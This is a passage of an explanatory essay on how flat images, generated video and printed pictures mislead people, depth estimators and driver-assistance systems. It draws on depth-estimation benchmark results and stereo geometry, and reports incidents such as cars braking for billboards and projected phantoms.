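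An AI watermark can also lead people to mistake a real image for a fabrication. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (December 2026) examined a watermarked photo of the American congressman watching football with his father, which people took to be fake. The photo was real, but someone had used AI software to blur parts of it to protect the family's privacy. A version without the AI edits later appeared. The watermark correctly indicated that AI software had changed the file, but it didn't show whether the scene had taken place.

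#### Why pixels are weak evidence on their own

Nearly all the tests contain about as many generated clips as real ones. If generated clips are rarer in practice, false alarms become a bigger problem. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 clips in someone's feed are generated, and this person does as well as the students in *DF26*. They would catch about 26 of the generated clips but also mistake 228 of the 950 real ones for generated, so only about one in ten of the clips they flagged would be generated.

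A model with GPT-5's results on Veo clips would reject 19 real clips and about six generated ones. Nearly a quarter of its rejections would be correct, but it would accept 44 of the 50 fakes as real. Neither the person nor the model could be sure from the picture whether a clip was real, although a rejection might be a good reason to look for its source.

The people in the experiments had to rely on visible flaws, and sometimes on sound. Fact-checkers rely heavily on accounts, dates and original footage. Chatbots seem to depend mostly on watermarks and what they find online, so they are better at repeating an existing fact-check than at checking a video themselves.

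A world model in training usually has none of these aids, because it receives only the frames unless the developer keeps each clip's account, date and signature. The developer could preserve this information by adding each clip's source to its caption, like the tags that helped a generator learn dancing from rendered video. That would work only for clips whose source the developer knows, and a fake with its marks removed would still enter the training data as real footage.

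## Flat pictures taken for solid objects, from depth estimation to cars

When a self-driving car approaches a billboard showing a truck, its software only has to detect that the truck isn't on the road, not who made the picture or whether the scene is real. The car's cameras can also view the billboard again from another position, which someone judging a finished clip can't do.

### What a second view adds

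A camera records the direction of each thing it sees but not its distance. In the standard simplified model, an object's width in the image is

width in pixels = focal length × real width / distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a real car 1.8 metres wide and 60 metres away is 30 pixels wide in the image. A printed car 0.6 metres wide, on a billboard 20 metres away, is also 30 pixels wide. If the print is good and the edges of the billboard are out of view, the two images can be identical. Software then cannot determine which scene it has been given, although it can still estimate which is more likely.

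A second camera beside the first one can separate the two scenes, because nearby things shift more between the two images than distant ones:

disparity = baseline × focal length / distance

The baseline is the distance between the cameras, and the disparity is how far a point shifts from one image to the other. With a baseline of 0.12 metres, the printed car shifts by 0.12 × 1,000 / 20 = 6 pixels. A real car 60 metres away would shift by 2 pixels. A system that measures a shift of 6 pixels can work out that the surface is 20 metres away, whatever is printed on it.

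A single camera on a moving car also gets a second view, slightly later. After the car drives 10 metres closer, the printed car has doubled in width to 60 pixels, while a real parked car would have grown only to 36. This is less reliable than using two cameras at once, because a real car may have moved between the two views.

Both methods work less well at longer distances. If the billboard is 100 metres away and the printed car appears to be 300 metres away, the disparities are 1.2 and 0.4 pixels, so the difference between them shrinks from 4 pixels to 0.8. At 108 km/h a car covers those 100 metres in a little over three seconds, and its software may have to decide whether to brake before it can measure that difference well.

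### Depth estimators tested on pictures

Depth estimators are programs that estimate distances from images. Many use a single image and have learned from examples how perspective, shading and familiar sizes relate to distance. A good picture contains all these cues, so it should mislead them.

For *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues collected almost 3,000 scenes with five kinds of illusion: paintings on walls or floors, printed or drawn pictures, video replayed on screens, holograms, and mirrors or similar surfaces. Most come from online videos, which don't record the true distances. The researchers estimated the distances with Depth Anything V2, a popular single-image estimator, then corrected the pictured areas by assuming that each picture lies in the same plane as the surface around it.

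Mirror videos were hard to find online, so the researchers made some with Sora and two other video generators. When objects moved in the generated videos, their reflections often moved differently, so the team mostly used still scenes.

For the main test, the researchers filmed 72 real scenes with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side, and measured the true distances with a laser-based depth camera. These scenes cover only paintings, printed pictures and replayed video. The table shows errors in disparity within the pictured areas:

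| Method | What it uses | Average error | Points off by more than 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric3D, rescaled | One image | 5.7 pixels | 66% |
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 5.8 pixels | 61% |
| Depth Pro, rescaled | One image | 4.4 pixels | 45% |
| VGGT | Several views | 6.2 pixels | 53% |
| DUSt3R | Several views | 6.7 pixels | 53% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Matching between two images | 1.6 pixels | 24% |
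| Selective-RAFT | Matching between two images | 1.6 pixels | 23% |
| Yao and colleagues' own model | Both approaches | 1.8 pixels | 27% |

"Rescaled" means the researchers used the true distances to correct a model's overall scale. Without that correction, Metric3D was off by more than two pixels at 94% of points and Depth Pro at 87%.

The pictures may not cause all of these errors. Yao and colleagues also tested the models on Booster, an existing collection with many shiny and transparent objects. Even on Booster's non-transparent surfaces, Depth Anything V2 was off by more than two pixels at 47% of points. Depth Pro did worse there, at 53%, than on the pictures. The comparison is rough because the two collections differ in other ways, but it suggests that the single-image models have considerable trouble with exact distances even without misleading pictures. Pictures still seem to have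 a substantial effect on Depth Anything V2, since its average error was twice as large on them.

More surprisingly, VGGT and DUSt3R did about as badly as the single-image models, even though they can compare several views and so could have used the geometry. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias toward single-image cues. If they are right, a second view helps only when the model gives it enough weight.

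RAFT-Stereo finds the same small patch in both images and measures how far it has shifted. Ink on paper looks nearly the same through both lenses, so a detailed picture is easy to match, much easier than a blank wall.

#### Glass and mirrors

Matching fails on some materials, such as glass. A patch of glass may show a reflection from one position and the room behind it from another, so the software finds no consistent match or matches the wrong things.

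A stereo system can match a reflection perfectly between two views and still get the mirror's depth wrong. Suppose a mirror hangs three metres from the camera and a lamp stands two metres in front of the mirror. The lamp's reflection has exactly the same disparity as a real lamp five metres away, seen through a hole in the wall. Adding more cameras helps only if one of them can see the mirror's frame or the back of the wall. Information about what mirrors look like and where people hang them is more useful.

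Yao and colleagues designed their model to combine both kinds of evidence. It makes one depth estimate by matching two images and another from a single image. A vision-language model then receives the scene and both estimates, with a prompt about glass, mirrors and similar materials, and helps determine how much weight to give the matching in each part of the image.

These are the shares of points in Booster that were off by more than two pixels:

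| Method | Transparent surfaces | Other surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 78% | 47% |
| Depth Pro, rescaled | 64% | 53% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 68% | 13% |
| Yao and colleagues' model | 57% | 10% |

The combined model did best on both, though it was still wrong at more than half of the points on transparent surfaces. In a separate comparison on such surfaces, matching alone was wrong at 80% of points. Adding single-image depth lowered this to 68%, and then adding the vision-language model lowered it to 57%.

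On pictures, the combined model did slightly worse than plain matching. This is a little disappointing because, according to a later paper that reprints the results, only the combined model had been trained on the illusion scenes.

### What happens when the surroundings are missing

The later paper, *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025), examines how single-image depth estimators depend on what surrounds a picture. Its main example is a flat stretch of road with a pattern on it. Depth Anything V2 correctly estimated that the road was flat when it received the whole street scene, but estimated that there were large obstacles on the road when it received only the part with the pattern.

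The researchers collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements, and marked the area of each illusion by hand. They made four crops of every photograph, with the illusion filling at least 40% of each crop. Then they calculated two scores. One measures how much false structure a model adds to a surface that is really smooth, and the other measures how much its estimate for the same surface changes between the full photograph and the crop. Lower is better for both:

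| Model | False structure | Change after cropping (× 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything, small version | 460 | 6.8 |
| ZoeDepth | 589 | 15.1 |
| Depth Pro | 649 | 16.0 |
| Depth Anything V2, large version | 995 | 14.7 |
| Marigold | 1,427 | 47.0 |
| Depth Anything V2 after retraining | 59 | 1.9 |

In a control test, editing the illusion out of the image reduced the false-structure score from about 861 to 54 and the cropping score from 7.4 to 1.4. Cropping alone therefore explains only a small part of the change.

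The researchers rescale the depths within each illusion before measuring, so a high score doesn't measure how tall a phantom obstacle would be in metres. The cropping score ignores the direction of the change, so it shows that the surroundings matter, but not that removing them always strengthens the illusion. Removing them does strengthen it in the road example. This is to be expected, because the full photograph includes the edge of the painting and the ordinary pavement around it.

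A car loses these surroundings as it gets closer, because a large picture fills more and more of the camera's view.

#### Teaching a model that pictures are flat

Nguyen and colleagues then retrained Depth Anything V2. They penalised false structure inside the illusions and, everywhere else, rewarded estimates that matched the original model's. On the stereo-camera scenes from Yao and colleagues, which were not in the training data, the share of points off by more than two pixels fell from 61% to 27%. That is close to RAFT-Stereo's 24%, although the retrained model still used only one image.

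A photograph of a real pothole can still be identical to a photograph of a perfect painting of one. But most photographs of pictures contain some clue, such as a border or a smooth surface around the edge, and the retrained model has presumably learned to use these clues or to predict flat surfaces more often.

Training a model to expect flatness can make it worse at judging real depth. A model that called every surface flat would get a perfect score for false structure but would be useless in a car. One simpler way of retraining reduced the score to 28, but the model then correctly identified the closer of two points in ordinary photographs only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers' preferred method kept this figure at 96%, compared with 97% for a version trained without the penalty. They didn't test it on real potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, where wrongly predicting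 a flat surface would do the most harm.

### Cameras that acted on a picture

In November 2018, a traffic camera in Ningbo, China, recorded Dong Mingzhu, chair of the appliance maker Gree, as crossing the street on a red light. Tang (2018) reported that the camera had picked up her face from an advertisement on the side of a bus. According to Li, in *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*, the bus was moving, and the system displayed her image on a huge street screen meant to shame jaywalkers. The police deleted the record and promised to upgrade the system.

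A facial recognition system in China correctly identified a woman from her picture on a bus advertisement, but mistook the picture for the woman herself and labelled her a jaywalker. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker* raises doubts about the system's liveness detection, which checks that a camera is looking at a living person instead of a picture. Checking only for movement would not have been enough, because the bus carried her face along the street.

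#### When the depth sensors found nothing

Cars with radar can use it to check what their cameras detect, but they don't always do so. In 2020, researchers at Ben-Gurion University reported that projected or briefly displayed images of people and road signs could trigger driver-assistance systems. A WIRED article, *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, describes tests in which a Tesla stopped for a projected pedestrian and a Mobileye system displayed the wrong speed limit.

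*Demo*, a short paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues about the same research, explains what went wrong in the Tesla. The camera detected an object where the depth sensors found nothing solid, and the software treated the object as real.

This need not be a foolish rule. Suppose p is the probability that a detected pedestrian is real. Braking is then the better choice if

p × cost of a collision > (1 − p) × cost of braking for nothing

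If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever its software estimates more than a 0.1% chance that the pedestrian is real. It should therefore brake even when the estimated chance that the pedestrian is only a picture is 99%. So braking alone doesn't show that the software mistook the picture for a person, just as an infant who grasps at a photograph of a toy may not believe that the toy is there.

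Ben Nassi made a similar point to WIRED, saying that a system that ignored everything its other sensors didn't confirm would "probably have some accidents". His team built a program that weighs depth, light and context before accepting a road sign. It rejected phantoms much more reliably, though Nassi conceded that it wasn't perfect.

Charlie Miller, who led vehicle security at the self-driving company Cruise, replied that fully autonomous cars had already solved the problem with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Lidar doesn't detect what an image shows, so his argument is convincing for a projected pedestrian, which has no body for the laser to hit, but less so for an image of a road sign, because real road signs are flat too.

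#### Billboards on ordinary roads

Pictures can mislead cars even when nobody intends them to. In April 2021, the Tesla owner Andy Weedman worked out why his Model 3 kept braking on the same stretch of road. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps "Slamming on the Brakes" When It Sees Stop Sign* reports that Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance system, was reacting to a stop sign printed on a billboard. In his video, the car is travelling at 35 miles per hour when it detects the sign and brakes to a stop in the road.

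In 2024, an L9 Pro from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto braked abruptly on a highway in Hubei province, and the car behind ran into it. *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China's Li Auto Says* (Wu, 2024) reports that the company confirmed its system had mistaken a truck pictured on a billboard for a real one. The police held the owner of the L9 Pro fully responsible. A year earlier, another Li Auto model had made an emergency stop for a picture of a runner.

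The car had radar as well as cameras, but an expert told Wu that the type of radar in such cars is less sensitive to objects that aren't moving. If so, the radar couldn't reliably rule out a parked truck ahead, because it might have missed a real one too.

The billboard's height could have provided a better clue. 海峡都市报's *误把广告牌当真车 高速紧急刹车致后车追尾* (2024), a Chinese newspaper report on the crash, quotes an engineer who says that several cameras would solve the problem, because they can measure an object's height above the ground. On a flat road, one camera may be enough. Every point on the road surface appears below the horizon, so a truck whose wheels appear above the horizon can't be on the road. Hills make this rule less reliable, since the road ahead may rise above the camera.

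The crash also shows that braking for nothing can be dangerous. If a collision with the detected object is only ten times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake when p is above about 9%, and recognising a billboard becomes much more important.

### Driving systems in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests have mostly used the opposite kind of picture, which hides an obstacle instead of depicting one. In March 2025, the YouTuber Mark Rober showed a Tesla Model Y driving through a wall painted to look like the road ahead. A Lexus with lidar stopped in front of it, as Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* recounts. Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot instead of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system, and that the lidar maker Luminar had supplied the Lexus.

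Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD switched on. Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall*, reports a clear difference between two generations of the system:

| Car | Computer and software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model Y | Hardware 3, FSD 12.5 | Failed to detect the wall in any run, so the driver had to brake |
| Cybertruck | Hardware 4, FSD 13 | Detected the wall early and stopped in every run |

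According to Futurism, the Model Y detected the wall only when the car was almost touching it and its shadow had appeared on the surface.

Both cars relied on cameras alone, so the Cybertruck's success is fairly good evidence that a car doesn't need lidar to detect a painted wall. In principle, the Model Y could have used its own movement to detect the wall, because a painted road expands differently from a real one as a car approaches. The Cybertruck had better cameras, a newer computer and newer software that processed video at full resolution, and Paul's test can't show which of these differences mattered. The test was also informal and used only one wall, but it is fairly good evidence that some cars on the road in 2025 still failed in this way.

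The evidence about cars braking for things that aren't there is less direct. In June 2026, the American road-safety regulator NHTSA closed its investigation of sudden braking in about 695,000 Teslas from 2021 and 2022. It had received 314 complaints by February 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 45 reported incidents for 2024, 19 for 2025 and 3 for the first half of 2026. NHTSA found no collisions, and noted that some of the data were consistent with Tesla's switch in 2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

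Tesla's software updates may well have reduced the problem, but drivers may also have stopped reporting it. NHTSA observed that complaints tended to rise with publicity. Many complaints mention shadows on the road, and the summary doesn't mention billboards or other pictures, so the decline is weak evidence of how these cars respond to a printed stop sign. NHTSA states that closing the case doesn't mean there was no defect.

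In a Belgian road test in July 2026, FSD recognised real 30 km/h signs but often still displayed a limit of 50 km/h, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). No picture misled the car here, but the error is similar to obeying an advertisement, because in both cases the car recognises a sign and gets wrong what the sign requires.

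Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the billboard and projection tests on the systems sold in 2026. It is therefore unknown whether the newest cars would still brake for Weedman's billboard, though their cameras and software have improved a great deal since 2021.

#### A stop sign on a T-shirt

Better depth measurement wouldn't prevent every error of this kind. In 2024, Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, found that Waymo's driverless cars stopped when he stood near the road in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) lists this as a misreading of the shirt. The cars have lidar, so they had good information showing where the shirt was and that a man was wearing it.

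The cars may have stopped for another reason. Carscoops reports that some viewers thought the first car stopped because Carr seemed about to step into traffic, in which case stopping would be sensible. Carr tried again to answer this objection, but it is always hard to tell whether a car is reacting to the shirt or to the person wearing it beside the road.

A picture of a stop sign is nearly the same thing as a stop sign, since both are flat and have the same shape and word, whereas a picture of a truck lacks the truck's depth, weight and almost everything else that matters to a driver. Drivers must obey a stop sign even when a road worker is holding it. A sign is binding because of who put it there and why, which a car can only infer from the surroundings.

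### How people deal with the same pictures

People also misjudge depth in flat images. In *Illusions in Humans and AI*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain that the brain works out distances from flat images on the retina, using cues such as perspective, shading, relative size and which objects cover others. Single-image depth estimators learn much the same cues. The cues mislead people in the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal bars seem to differ in length because they lie between converging lines. Traffic engineers use such effects to slow drivers down, with road markings that make them feel they are going faster.

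Street artists rely on the same cues when they paint a hole in the pavement. The illusion usually works best from one particular spot and can fail when a passer-by steps aside. By the formula, moving the camera in the earlier example 0.6 metres sideways would shift the billboard by 30 pixels and a real car 60 metres away by 10. The difference is 20 pixels, compared with 4 for the two fixed cameras, which is why a step is so effective.

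People on foot can also bend down and touch the pavement, but a driver has to judge from a distance, as a self-driving car does. Drivers can still use two eyes and the movement of their own car, but they also know what a billboard is. Its frame, posts and position beside the road suggest that the truck on it is part of an advertisement, so drivers don't need to measure how far away the truck is.

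Other drivers' reactions are another clue. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a driver who sees what looks like a stop sign, notices that the cars ahead aren't stopping for it, and concludes that it probably isn't one. They wrote rules of this kind for a simulated car. For instance, if several cars ahead avoid the same part of a lane, the program infers that an obstacle is there, even if its own camera has missed it.

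Kimbrell and colleagues report that the rules corrected errors about traffic lights and obstacles in the simulator, but these experiments didn't include pictures of signs. The method also relies on there being other traffic, and on those drivers seeing the road correctly. If most of the cars ahead ran the same software, they might all stop for the same billboard, and the system in the car behind would treat their stopping as confirmation that the sign was real.

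A system could instead learn about billboards and screens from examples, as people do, unless its developer has filtered out most of the video that shows them.
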